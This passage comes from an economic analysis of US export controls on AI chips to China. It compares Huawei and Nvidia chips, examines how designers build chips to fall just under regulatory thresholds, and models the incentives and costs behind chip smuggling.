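A Chinese buyer deciding whether to pay for a smuggled chip will compare it with the best alternative, which may be a domestic chip. Huawei's leading chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, had about 80 per cent of the H200's TPP on paper, according to McGuire, and more than five times the H20's. For a company that could get 910Cs, the B300's advantage in late 2025 was therefore closer to 4.4 times than to the 23.6 times it had over the H20.

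The 910C performs worse in practice than its specifications suggest, though. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that it delivered only 60 per cent of the H100's performance. Software is one reason. Epoch AI says that Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but that they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950, was weaker on paper. It comes in two versions with the same computing die. The 950PR is for prefill, and the 950DT has faster memory for generating text. The table compares them with the Nvidia chips, using a memory bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes a second for the B300.

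| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | B300's lead in TPP | B300's lead in memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 23.6 | 2.0 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| Ascend 910C | about 12,700 | about 3,200 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| Ascend 950PR | about 8,000 | 1,600 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Ascend 950DT | about 8,000 | 4,000 | 7.0 | 2.0 |

Epoch AI attributes the step backwards to manufacturing. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC in Taiwan, whereas Huawei now relies much more on China's SMIC. Larger dies are more likely to contain defects, particularly on a less mature process. Huawei therefore probably cut each of the chip's two computing dies from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres to get more working ones. For a buyer who depends on domestic chips, the gap grew in 2026 because foreign chips improved while domestic ones got worse.

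The 950 still compares well with the H20 on computing speed. Huawei claims that its Atlas 350, a card built on a slightly reduced 950PR, has 2.8 times the H20's performance. The claim fits the 16-bit speeds that *Ascend 910*, a technical reference page, takes from Huawei's white paper: 425 trillion operations a second for the reduced chip and 148 trillion for the H20. But the reduced chip reads memory at only 1,400 gigabytes a second, about a third of the H20's rate, so the H20 should remain better at generating text for a few users at a time.

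Lower prices narrow the gap here too. In an earlier comparison, Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that the older Ascend 910B had a third of the H100's computing performance at a third of the price. For the 950DT, Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000, half that of a B300. At these prices, the B300 delivers about 3.4 times as much computing per dollar and the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* repeats a reported price of about $16,000 for that card and warns readers to treat it with caution.

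Huawei also compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 910Cs for a total TPP of about 4.9 million, compared with about 4 million for a standard Nvidia rack of 72 B300s. Such a system can narrow the gap for work that divides well among many chips, but it uses more than five times as many chips as the Nvidia rack.

### How long the gap might last

Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that controls can maintain a performance gap for long. They point to Britain's restrictions on exporting textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, which failed to stop rivals in Europe and the United States from acquiring the technology. They also argue that controls give the restricted country a strong reason to develop its own chips.

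Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030 because of manufacturing limits. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Rubin fits about 224 million. SMIC cannot easily close that gap without the most advanced lithography machines, which the United States and its allies also restrict. Nvidia released the B200 in late 2024, and the first Ascend chip that Epoch AI expects to approach it is due in late 2028. McGuire reached a similar conclusion from Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans.

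For the next few years, the manufacturing evidence is more informative than the historical comparison because it shows what Huawei lacks. That evidence would be much less informative if SMIC obtained better machines or found another way to raise density. Epoch AI's forecast concerns the gap between Huawei and Nvidia's best chip, so Huawei could still overtake a permitted chip if BIS keeps the performance limit fixed. McGuire expects Huawei to pass the H200 with the Ascend 960, due at the end of 2027.

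### How many alternatives buyers can get

Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely. The US Commerce Department expected all of China to make about 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that Huawei alone made 800,000. For 2026, Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million Ascends, or 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia. Huawei's output would therefore be under 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and at most 6 per cent anywhere in Epoch AI's range.

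A shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's chip production. About half of its 2026 chips are 950PRs, which don't use this memory. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese suppliers can provide enough of it for only about 240,000 other chips. The rest depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers supplied, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during 2026.

Liang (2026) reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that the chip had already sold out there by August. Huawei's Eric Xu has said that the company now sells more AI chips in China than Nvidia does, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Those sales are probably due in large part to Nvidia's absence, and they do not mean that Huawei can meet demand. In *Jensen Huang is back*, Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) cite an analyst who says that SMIC is running at 98 per cent of capacity and that buyers such as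 DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the latest chips.

H200s are also scarce, although the rules have allowed licensed sales since January 2026. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that exports to China had been "minimal" so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October, which would be about 80,000 chips at $30,000 each. It stopped shipping them in November (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent (Ya Libnan, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

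Beijing has also restricted the supply. Kok and colleagues report that it withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong. Those chips would have added about two-thirds as much computing capacity as Huawei's 2026 output.

Until November, many Chinese companies could rent access to chips they could not buy. One analyst cited by Kok and colleagues estimated that data centres abroad supplied roughly 30 per cent of the AI computing available to Chinese firms. IFP projected that this rented capacity would grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later, but that was before BIS restricted remote access.

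The gap of 3.5 therefore applies only to a company that can get H200s. For a company that can get an Ascend 950 but not an H200 or a 910C, a B300 offers about seven times the TPP. A company still waiting for its Ascends has to compare a smuggled chip with the older hardware it already owns.

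## How chip designers respond to a threshold

Many of the chips that Chinese buyers can legally import are altered versions of restricted designs. Nvidia has repeatedly taken a chip too powerful to export to China under the rule in force, reduced the feature that the rule measures, and kept most of the rest. The altered chip is more useful to buyers when they have less need for the reduced feature.

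### Why products gather just under a limit

Economists call such a rule a notch, because a small change in a product causes a jump in its legal or tax treatment. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,799 and a low enough density may need no ordinary licence, while one at 4,800 needs a licence that BIS will probably refuse. The extra unit of performance adds almost nothing to the chip's value, but the designer loses a whole market. A designer whose best chip exceeds the threshold therefore has good reason to make a version just below it. Reducing performance further would make the chip less attractive without changing its legal status.

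In *Car notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2012) measured this behaviour among carmakers. The US Gas Guzzler Tax on inefficient new cars rises in steps. The tax is $1,000 on a car rated at 22.4 miles per gallon and zero on one rated at 22.5. Fuel-economy labels also have steps because they round the rating to a whole number, so 22.4 appears as 22 and 22.5 as 23.

Both kinds of step fall at fuel-economy ratings ending in .5. If carmakers ignored the steps, ratings ending in .4 and .5 would be about equally common. Instead, ratings clustered at or just above .5 and were scarce just below it. Sallee and Slemrod concluded that manufacturers adjust their ratings precisely enough to qualify for the better treatment.

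Chip designers have a stronger incentive than carmakers to design to a threshold, because a carmaker that misses it can pay the tax and still sell the car, while a chip designer that misses it usually loses the sale. Their adjustments may also do less for the policy's aim. A car that gains a tenth of a mile per gallon burns slightly less fuel, but a chip with slower links may be almost as useful for the AI work that BIS wants to prevent.

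There are too few chips for a statistical test like the one on cars, but their specifications show a similar pattern. The figures for the gaming cards come from Nvidia's published speeds, and those for the RTX Pro 6000D and Biren's BR100 from press reports.

| Chip | Measured feature cut | Limit | Margin below limit | Useful feature kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Links, from 600 to 400 GB/s | 600 | 33% | TPP of 4,992 |
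| H800 | Links, from 900 to 400 GB/s | 600 | 33% | TPP of 15,832 |
| Biren BR100 | Links, from 640 to 576 GB/s | 600 | 4% | TPP of about 16,400 |
| H20 | TPP, from 15,832 to 2,368 | 2,400 | 1.3% | Fast memory and links |
| RTX 4090 D | TPP, from about 5,290 to 4,710 | 4,800 | 2% | Memory and most gaming speed |
| RTX 5090 D | TPP, from about 6,700 to 4,750 | 4,800 | 1% | Memory and gaming speed |
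| RTX 5090 D V2 | Memory bandwidth, from 1,792 to 1,344 GB/s | 1,400 | 4% | TPP of about 4,750 |
| RTX Pro 6000D | Memory bandwidth, from 1,792 to 1,398 GB/s | 1,400 | 0.1% | Newest generation of circuits, large memory |

A chip that falls just below a limit was not always designed to do so. AMD's MI325X is only about 0.5 per cent below the TPP limit of January 2026, but AMD launched the chip more than a year earlier, and BIS set the limit to fit it.

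### Slower links with full computing speed

Nvidia made the A800 and H800 comply with the October 2022 rule by slowing the links between chips and leaving the TPP unchanged. The links run at 400 GB/s, 33 per cent below the rule's limit of 600 GB/s. This margin is larger than for the later chips partly because the rule counted all of a chip's connections together. The H800 also has a 128 GB/s connection to the rest of the server, which brings its total to 528 GB/s.

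DeepSeek's experience shows the extra engineering a capable buyer had to do because of the slower links. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a training cluster of 2,048 H800s in servers of eight. DeepSeek's engineers avoided tensor parallelism, which splits each matrix calculation among several chips that must constantly exchange results. They assigned different layers of the model to different groups of chips and scheduled calculations to run while data moved between chips. They also wrote their own communication software to reduce the share of each chip's processing capacity used for moving data.

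*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) says DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism in training because of the reduced link speed. It adds that each server had eight fast network cards to make up for some of the loss. Nvidia puts the same number in its own H100 servers, so the cards probably added little expense, and the workaround mainly took engineering time. DeepSeek also trained its R1 reasoning model on H800s (CSIS, 2025).

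The same threshold affected the Chinese designer Biren, which relied on TSMC in Taiwan to make its BR100. The 2022 rules stopped foreign factories from making chips above the limits for Chinese customers. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2022 that Biren had changed its design to stay eligible, and the link speed listed on Biren's website fell from 640 to 576 GB/s. The chip's computing speed, on paper slightly higher than the H100's, did not have to change. BIS ended this option in October 2023 by dropping the link condition and adding Biren to the Entity List.

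Limits on link speed were also hard to enforce. CSIS notes that a manufacturer could understate the speed, or sell a chip with "configurable" speeds that the buyer could raise after delivery. When software sets the speed, the limit holds only if the buyer can't override that software.

### Less computing with fast memory

Nvidia made the opposite trade with the H20, cutting its TPP by 85 per cent because the October 2023 rule limited computing speed and density. The rule no longer limited link speed, so Nvidia restored it to the H100's 900 GB/s. Nvidia could also give the chip fast memory, because no limit on memory bandwidth applied yet. AMD had its own chip for China, the MI308. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* lists both the MI308 and the H20 among the chips that President Trump approved for sale.

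Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned designers against this practice in December 2023. If a company redesigned a chip around a "cut line" in a way that enabled AI work, she said, "I'm going to control it the very next day" (CSIS). But the H20 was on sale in China for more than a year before the government restricted it, and a designer that expects a year of sales can still profit from a redesign.

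Gaming cards had a separate threshold, a TPP of 4,800. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempted cards below it so that the rule would not cover more and more ordinary hardware over time, but the threshold is fixed and the top gaming cards have exceeded it. Nvidia cut the TPP of the RTX 4090 by about 11 per cent to make the 4090 D, and cut the TPP of the next-generation RTX 5090 by about 29 per cent to make the 5090 D. Nvidia could have notified BIS and waited for a decision on the original 4090, but redesigning the card avoided that delay and uncertainty.

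The 5090 D lost speed mainly in the matrix arithmetic that TPP measures. Players noticed little difference, and AI users kept all 32 gigabytes of fast memory. Nvidia's software also makes gaming cards less suitable for large-scale AI by stopping them from exchanging data directly. Gupta and colleagues report that the start-up Tiny Corp. published altered software in 2024 that removed this block on the RTX 4090. Such changes could make clusters of gaming cards more useful, although the cards still lack the fast dedicated links of data-centre chips.

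### Designing around the memory limits of 2025

When the government restricted the H20 in April 2025, chip designers had a new target, a reported memory bandwidth limit of 1,400 GB/s. Reuters reported that the RTX Pro 6000D, a server chip for China, reached 1,398 GB/s. Nvidia used ordinary graphics memory instead of the H20's stacked memory, which made the chip cheaper but left it without the H20's main advantage in generating text.

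The reported limit of 1,700 GB/s on combined memory and input/output bandwidth constrained the design further. Memory used 1,398 GB/s, which left about 300 GB/s for all other connections. A standard server connection takes 128 GB/s, so there was no room for chip-to-chip links like the H20's. Designers could therefore preserve much less of the chip's value than under earlier rules, at least for large models that run across many chips.

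In response, Nvidia made a second version of the 5090 D with a quarter less memory and a quarter less bandwidth. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) reports that Chinese regulators then banned purchases of two other chips of this kind, the RTX Pro 6000D and the H20, ostensibly to promote domestic chips.

### Why the 2026 rule discourages China-only versions

The January 2026 rule makes it harder to get a licence for a chip built only for China, because BIS reserved case-by-case review for chips already on the American market. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) takes this condition to exclude "bespoke designs solely for export".

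The availability condition appears in the rule's introduction, but the binding text has a cap with a similar effect, which ties exports to American sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security identifies each chip by its TPP, memory bandwidth, link bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power, so a version with slower memory would count as a different chip with no American sales. To export any, the designer would first have to sell that version in the United States, where customers can buy something better. An exporter must also explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch.

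These conditions apply only to chips that need a licence. A designer can still make a China-only chip that stays below the ordinary licensing levels, as the RTX Pro 6000D was meant to. Such a chip would be much weaker than an H200, but it would not need American buyers or laboratory tests, and it could sell while licensed H200s remain scarce.

### Did smuggling replace legal workarounds?

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that the 2023 revision "appears to have successfully covered the relevant chips", so smuggling replaced legal workarounds. On this view, widespread smuggling is a sign that the thresholds define AI chips well. The paper is about a proposed security processor inside AI chips that could prove to other countries how an owner is using them. An agreement based on this processor would need a workable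 definition of an AI chip, and Aarne and Petrie offer the American thresholds as evidence that one is possible.

The revision restricted the A800 and H800, but it did not end legal workarounds. Nvidia designed the H20 to meet the new limits, and by April 2025 three Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million of them. The H20 had a much lower TPP than the two earlier chips but more memory bandwidth than either.

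The evidence on smuggling is also thin. Aarne and Petrie cite two press reports from August 2024, one in *The New York Times* and one in *The Information*. These show that smuggling was widespread ten months after the revision, but not how much it had increased. Some smuggling certainly predated the revision, because Reuters described dealers selling restricted Nvidia chips in China in June 2023. The generative AI boom was also raising demand for chips, so smuggling might have grown even under the old rule. It is more defensible to claim that the revision gave some buyers a new reason to smuggle, while others switched to the H20.

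In the spring of 2023, a company that smuggled in an H100 got no more total processing performance (TPP) than it could have bought legally in an H800. The main gain was faster links between chips, and DeepSeek showed that good engineers could do without them. Six months later, under a tighter threshold, a smuggled H100 offered 6.7 times the TPP of the best permitted chip. Tightening a threshold therefore increases the incentive to smuggle, because designers can no longer sell legal chips that perform nearly as well as the banned ones. A low level of smuggling can mean that a rule restricts very little.

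Tighter measurement may still reduce the total supply of chips. Nvidia could deliver H800s through ordinary sales channels, with a warranty and support, in whatever quantity its factories allowed, while smugglers have to find, hide and move each shipment of H100s.

### Replacing strong chips with many weaker ones

Sceptics of the controls doubt that a tight limit on each chip matters much if buyers can use more chips. CSIS calls using more chips inefficient but effective, and considers the failure to prevent it one of the main oversights of the 2022 rule. BIS added the density measure in 2023 partly to address this objection.

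Gupta and colleagues cite Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, trained on H20s, as proof that the method still works. They put the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance. That is hard to reconcile with the H20 having 15 per cent of the H100's TPP, although it may be fair for work that depends on memory. They also describe how Tencent got more from its hardware. It used a mixture-of-experts model, in which only part of the network processes each word fragment, did much of the training with 16-bit numbers, and spread the model's stored values across many chips with software from Microsoft.

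The table shows roughly how many more chips and network cards, and how much more power, it would take to match the total TPP of DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s with H20s. It assumes 700 watts for each H800, 400 watts for each H20 and one network card per chip.

| | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2,048 | about 13,700 |
| Servers of eight | 256 | about 1,710 |
| Power for the chips alone | 1.4 megawatts | 5.5 megawatts |
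| Network cards | 2,048 | about 13,700 |
| Total memory | 164 terabytes | about 1,310 terabytes |

China can supply the extra electricity more easily than it can supply advanced chips, so the extra power mainly adds cost. Networking is a harder limit. Using more chips requires more switches and cables, adds parts that can fail during a training run, and forces the developer to divide the same work into smaller pieces. Gupta and colleagues themselves say that communication between chips can drastically slow training. This is less of a problem for the H20 than for a weaker chip with slow links, because the H20 has the H100's link speed and enough memory to hold a larger share of the model.

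Better software does not remove the disadvantage, because developers with restricted chips can use it too. Aarne and Petrie make this point about efficiency gains in general, which let a small cluster do what once took a large one but also let the large cluster do more. Hunyuan-Large shows that a company can train a competitive model on H20s, but not that it could keep up with a rival that spends the same money on better chips.

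Chinese orders for H20s suggest that using more of these chips in place of restricted ones was expensive for training but cheap for generating text. The orders came to about $16 billion for 1.3 million chips. At that price, matching the computing speed of one H100, which matters more for training, cost roughly $82,000, while an H100 sold for around $30,000 elsewhere. Matching its memory bandwidth, which matters more for generating text, cost only about $10,000.

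The cost of matching a banned chip with permitted ones also falls quickly as the permitted chip improves. IFP expected the B30A, which Trump declined to allow, to have half the B300's computing dies and memory stacks at about half the price. Two B30As would therefore have matched one B300 for about the same money, not counting the cost of connecting more chips.

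## How the gap creates a profit from smuggling

The most a buyer will pay a smuggler for a restricted chip is roughly what it costs to match that chip with permitted ones. The threshold therefore affects smuggling mainly by setting this maximum price, while enforcement mainly affects the smuggler's costs.

### When smuggling pays

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that applied economics to law-breaking, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in other ways. Offenders in this model need no special motive. They simply face different costs and benefits from other people. A smuggler who cares only about average profit will ship a chip if:

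price in China − price abroad > handling cost + (chance of capture × loss on capture)

Handling covers front companies, false labels, freight and staff. The loss on capture includes the sale price the smuggler would have received, fines, and the money value of any prison time.

For example, a smuggler might buy a B300 for $40,000 abroad and sell it for $50,000 in China, a difference of $10,000. If handling costs $3,000 and the smuggler has a 5 per cent chance of being caught, which would mean losing the $50,000 sale and facing a punishment equivalent to $60,000 per chip, the expected costs are $3,000 + 0.05 × ($50,000 + $60,000) = $8,500. The smuggler therefore ships the chip and expects to make $1,500. The break-even sale price is about $48,400, or 21 per cent above the price abroad.

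Doubling the punishment in this example raises the break-even price to about $51,600. Doubling the chance of capture raises it to about $54,400, because the smuggler also loses more chips. The difference can be wider for smugglers who like taking risks. Becker showed that such offenders respond more to a higher chance of conviction than to an equal percentage increase in punishment, and cited American crime data that fitted this pattern. Catching more offenders costs the government more, so Becker looked for the level of enforcement that minimises the total loss to society. That level usually does not stop every offence.

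Real smuggling costs are hard to pin down. Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, estimated how much extra smugglers would have to charge to break even, depending on how they bought the chips:

- **Shell companies** that each buy about 100 chips a year from Nvidia's distributors would add about 25 per cent to the cost of a chip.
- **Cloud companies set up as fronts**, each buying about 8,000 chips a year and sending 80 per cent of them to China, would add about 3.2 per cent. Each front would cost some $2.4 million a year to run, but thousands of chips would share that cost.

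The estimates date from just before BIS tightened the thresholds in October 2023, and they are very uncertain. The 95 per cent range is 0.4 to 2,400 per cent for shell companies and 0.2 to 70 per cent for cloud fronts. The estimates make it plausible, but do not establish, that smuggling adds little to the price of an expensive chip.

### The most a buyer will pay

A buyer who can match a B300 with $100,000 of permitted chips has no reason to pay a smuggler $110,000. If the buyer needs only total processing performance (TPP) and can get any number of permitted chips, the ceiling is:

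highest price ÷ list price = restricted chip's TPP per dollar at list price ÷ permitted chip's TPP per dollar

The gaps in TPP per dollar from the earlier comparison of Nvidia's chips give these ceilings for a $40,000 B300:

- If the best permitted chip is the H20, the buyer would pay up to 5.16 times list, or about $206,000.
- If the buyer can get H200s at list price, the ceiling falls to 2.57 times list, or about $103,000.
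- If each H200 costs 25 per cent more because of the import duty, the ceiling is 2.57 × 1.25 = 3.2 times list, or about $128,500.

The duty on legal chips therefore helps smugglers of better chips, because it adds about $25,700 to what a buyer would pay for a smuggled B300.

High ceilings also let smugglers survive heavy losses. Suppose that handling costs nothing and that smugglers who are caught lose only their chips. At 5.16 times list price, they would break even while losing about 80 per cent of their shipments. At 2.57 times list price, they would break even while losing about 60 per cent.

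### What changes the ceiling

The ceiling depends on what the buyer needs the chips for, because the B300's lead is smaller in 8-bit speed and memory bandwidth than in TPP. The table gives the ceiling for three kinds of work as a multiple of the B300's list price, using the same chip prices throughout.

| What limits the buyer's work | H20 at list price | H200 at list price | H200 plus 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
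| TPP, including 4-bit speed | 5.16 | 2.57 | 3.2 |
| 8-bit computing speed | 3.3 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.44 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

A figure below 1 means the buyer would not choose a B300 even at list price. A company that mainly generates text and could buy all the H20s it wanted would have no reason to smuggle. When the government restricted the H20 in April 2025, it removed that option and probably gave some of these companies a reason to smuggle.

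Electricity raises the ceiling because the H20s that match one B300 draw about 8.4 kilowatts more than it does. At an assumed 8 US cents per kilowatt-hour, four years of continuous use would add about $23,000 to the cost of the H20s and raise the ceiling from 5.16 to about 5.7 times the list price. The extra power for H200s would cost only about $4,000 over the same period. Additional servers and networking also raise the ceiling.

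Software matters most when the legal alternative comes from another designer. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that AMD's best chip of 2025 was 12 per cent faster than Nvidia's at 16-bit arithmetic, yet they did not expect this to threaten Nvidia's dominance, partly because Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, is more efficient than AMD's and more software supports it. A Chinese company with years of CUDA code may pay a smuggler extra to avoid rewriting it for Huawei's chips.

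A shortage of permitted chips can raise the ceiling on a smuggler's price much further. The calculation above assumes that a buyer can get as many permitted chips as it needs, but CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) reported waits of more than half a year for chips just under the threshold. Grunewald and Aird cite a report of an A800, then legal, priced about 140 per cent above its usual retail price. A buyer in such a market compares the smuggler's price with the inflated price of a permitted chip, or with what it would lose by having no new chip.

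Grunewald and Aird thought that shortages caused most of the smuggling in 2023, and guessed that there would have been almost none if Chinese buyers had been able to buy enough A800s and H800s. Their guess fits the model, since an H800 computed as fast as an H100. If they were right, a generous threshold does little to discourage smuggling when buyers can't get the permitted chips. Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China in November 2026, so the ceiling of 2.57 times list price no longer applied to a buyer who needed new ones.

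The risks of owning smuggled chips lower the ceiling. A buyer could end up on BIS's Entity List and lose access to other American technology. That threat should matter more to a large company with business abroad than to a small firm that sells computing only inside China. Smuggled chips also usually come without a manufacturer's warranty or support. CNAS estimated that about 5 per cent of A100s in heavy use fail each year. At that rate, a buyer who could not repair or replace failed chips would lose about a tenth of the chips' total working time over four years. This would cut a ceiling of 2.57 times the list price to about 2.3 times.

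### A smaller gap may not be small enough

Narrowing the performance gap stops smuggling only if the ceiling falls below the smuggler's break-even price. Suppose smugglers break even at 1.25 times list price, the central estimate for shell companies. Cutting the ceiling from 5.16 to 2.57 times list roughly halves what a smuggled B300 is worth to its buyer, but the buyer and the smuggler can still both gain from a sale.

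Allowing the B30A could have brought the ceiling close to that break-even price. On IFP's cost estimate, a buyer would then have paid at most about 20 per cent extra for a whole cluster of B300s. The mark-up on the chips themselves could be somewhat higher, because part of a cluster's cost is networking and buildings. Smuggled chips also lack a warranty and carry a risk of sanctions, so many buyers would probably have chosen the legal ones. But China would also have been able to buy, legally, nearly as much computing power per dollar as the B300 offers.

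Smuggling can decline gradually as the gap narrows, because buyers do different work and face different risks, so each has its own ceiling. The buyers with the lowest ceilings drop out first, when their ceilings reach the break-even price. Companies that train large models at 4 bits would be among the last to stop, and they are among the companies the controls most aim to restrain.

### A price premium does not reveal the volume

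If anyone can start smuggling, competition pushes the price down towards cost. Suppose buyers would pay up to 2.57 times the list price and smugglers break even at 1.25 times. If one smuggler charges twice the list price, a rival can charge 1.8 times, and the undercutting can continue until the price approaches 1.25 times. The premium over the list price is then about 25 per cent, whether smugglers bring in 1,000 chips or 100,000.

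Under these conditions, allowing the H200 could reduce smuggling without changing the price of a smuggled B300, because fewer buyers would want one but each would still cost the same to smuggle. Stricter enforcement could raise the premium while reducing the number of chips smuggled, so a higher premium does not prove that smuggling has increased.

The smuggling market may be hard to enter. A smuggler needs a supplier who asks few questions, a route, and buyers who can pay. If only a few groups have all three, they can charge more than their costs, up to the most a buyer will pay. The premium can also rise with volume if smugglers have to use riskier suppliers as they expand. Price data alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

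Smuggling in Indonesia in the 1950s and 1960s shows the same difficulty. *A Theory of Smuggling with Application to Indonesia* (Pitt, 1979) studies exporters who evaded taxes on rubber and other crops. Between 1955 and 1964, rubber sold inside Indonesia for an average of almost 37 per cent more than an exporter could earn by selling it abroad legally. Legal exports continued even though they seemed to lose money.

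An earlier theory, Bhagwati and Hansen's *A Theoretical Analysis of Smuggling* (1973), could not explain this. It treated smuggling as trade that avoids taxes but has extra costs, such as a longer route. In their models, as Pitt describes them, these costs did not depend on how much a firm traded legally, so a firm would have no reason to keep exporting legally at a loss. Pitt argued that legal exports gave the smugglers cover. Much of the smuggling went through ordinary ports, where traders gave false weights, grades or invoices, and a firm that bought a lot of rubber but declared few exports would attract attention. In Pitt's model, competing firms make no profit overall because their gains from smuggling are offset by their losses on legal sales.

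Pitt could infer from the price difference that smuggling was taking place, but not how much. The difference for coffee was about 40 to 45 per cent in 1960 and 1961, then jumped to more than 200 per cent in 1962, when Indonesia adopted an export quota under an international agreement. Pitt concluded that smuggling had surged, that its difficulty had changed, or both. To estimate volumes for rubber, Pitt had to assume that the relationship between legal trade and the ease of smuggling stayed the same. On that assumption, smugglers moved about 262,000 tonnes in 1960, or 41 per cent of Indonesia's rubber trade.

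Legal trade could provide cover for chip smugglers too. The cloud fronts that Grunewald and Aird describe would keep about a fifth of their chips and rent them to real customers, so an inspector would find a working data centre. Licensed H200s in China could also make smuggled H200s harder to recognise. Allowing a stronger chip may therefore lower the smuggler's costs as well as the most a buyer will pay for smuggled chips. The cover would work best for smuggled chips of the same model as the licensed ones, since a B300 is harder to pass off as an H200 in an inspection.

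### Why smugglers should prefer the most powerful chips

A fixed cost per chip adds a smaller percentage to the price of an expensive chip than to the price of a cheap one. Grunewald and Aird estimate that using shell companies adds a little under $5,000 per chip. This is 47 per cent of the $10,000 they assumed for an A100, but only 14 per cent of the $35,000 they assumed for an H100.

This can change which chip is the better buy:

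| | A100 | H100 | H100 compared with A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 4,992 | 15,832 | 3.2 times |
| Price abroad | $10,000 | $35,000 | 3.5 times |
| Price with $4,800 of smuggling costs | $14,800 | $39,800 | 2.7 times |

The A100 offers about 10 per cent more total processing performance (TPP) per dollar than the H100 abroad, but once both are smuggled, the H100 offers about 18 per cent more. Top chips should therefore make up a larger share of smuggled chips than of the chips legal buyers abroad would choose at list prices.

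Adding the same fixed cost to two similar goods makes the better one relatively cheaper, so buyers shift towards it. This general principle is called the Alchian-Allen effect, which Borcherding and Silberberg trace to a 1964 textbook by Armen Alchian and William Allen. Borcherding and Silberberg note that the effect does not follow directly from the law of demand, so it needs its own evidence.

Ordinary trade provides some evidence. Hummels and Skiba (2003), in *Shipping the Good Apples Out?*, compared the prices that exporters charged different countries for goods in the same narrow category. Prices were higher where shipping cost more, as one would expect if exporters sent better versions there, and lower where percentage tariffs were higher. *A Test of the Alchian-Allen Conjecture with Transaction-level Trade Data* found the same two patterns in Kosovo's imports.

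Freight and false paperwork cost about the same for any chip of a given size, but the risk of seizure acts more like a percentage tax. A smuggler with a 5 per cent chance of losing a shipment expects to lose 5 per cent of its value, whether it contains A100s or B300s. The preference for top chips should therefore be strongest where seizure is unlikely and freight and paperwork are the main expenses.

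### What tax evasion reveals

Economists have more data on tax evasion than on chip smuggling. Fisman and Wei (2003), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, compared Hong Kong's records of exports to China with China's records of imports from Hong Kong. Without evasion or errors, the two should match for each product. In the 1998 records for 1,663 products, more value was missing from China's import records when the Chinese tax (tariff plus value-added tax) was higher. Each extra percentage point of tax was associated with a gap between exports and imports that was about 3 per cent larger.

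Importers evaded tax partly by declaring goods as similar products with lower rates. When two products were taxed at the same rate, more value went missing from the one that was similar to lower-taxed products. After accounting for this relabelling, Fisman and Wei found no sign that importers under-reported the total quantity of goods.

In 1996, for example, Chinese tax rates within narrow furniture categories differed by 20 percentage points on average, and the gap was 64 per cent larger for the highest-taxed products than for the lowest-taxed ones. After China made the rates uniform in 1997, this difference in the gap shrank to about 3 per cent.

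A performance threshold creates a similar opportunity because it puts similar-looking chips, such as the H100 and H20, into different legal categories. Grunewald and Aird expected smugglers to relabel restricted chips as unrestricted ones, and thought customs officers in many countries would not notice. Officers can check a false label more easily if the permitted and restricted chips are physically different, but this does not reduce the value of a restricted chip.

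Fisman and Wei found that taxes had little effect on evasion at low rates, a strong effect above the median rate of 34 per cent, and a weaker one at the highest rates. They suggest that evasion may have a fixed cost, so that a small saving is not worth the trouble. When a product was entirely exempt from import tariffs, a higher official rate had no effect on evasion.

The H200 resembles these taxed goods fairly closely. The same chip can enter China legally with a 25 per cent charge or illegally without one. If chip importers behaved like those in the study, this charge would cause little smuggling by itself. But the charge on an H200 is thousands of dollars, far more than importers could save by evading duty on a typical piece of furniture, so a fixed cost of evasion is less of an obstacle. In Grunewald and Aird's central estimates, smuggling an H200 through shell companies costs about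 as much as paying the charge, and using a cloud front costs much less. The cap on exports and the halt in shipments give buyers further reasons to smuggle.

The comparison is much weaker for a B300, because a Chinese buyer cannot expect to import one legally at any tax rate. If the difference between the ceiling and the list price is treated as a tax, the rate is 416 per cent when the H20 is the best permitted chip. Applying Fisman and Wei's estimate at that rate would multiply the ratio of exports to declared imports by nearly 200,000. That result is absurd because most of the tax rates they studied were far lower. Their work supports the claim that a larger gain attracts more evasion, but it is not a basis for predicting how many more chips smugglers will carry when the performance gap widens.

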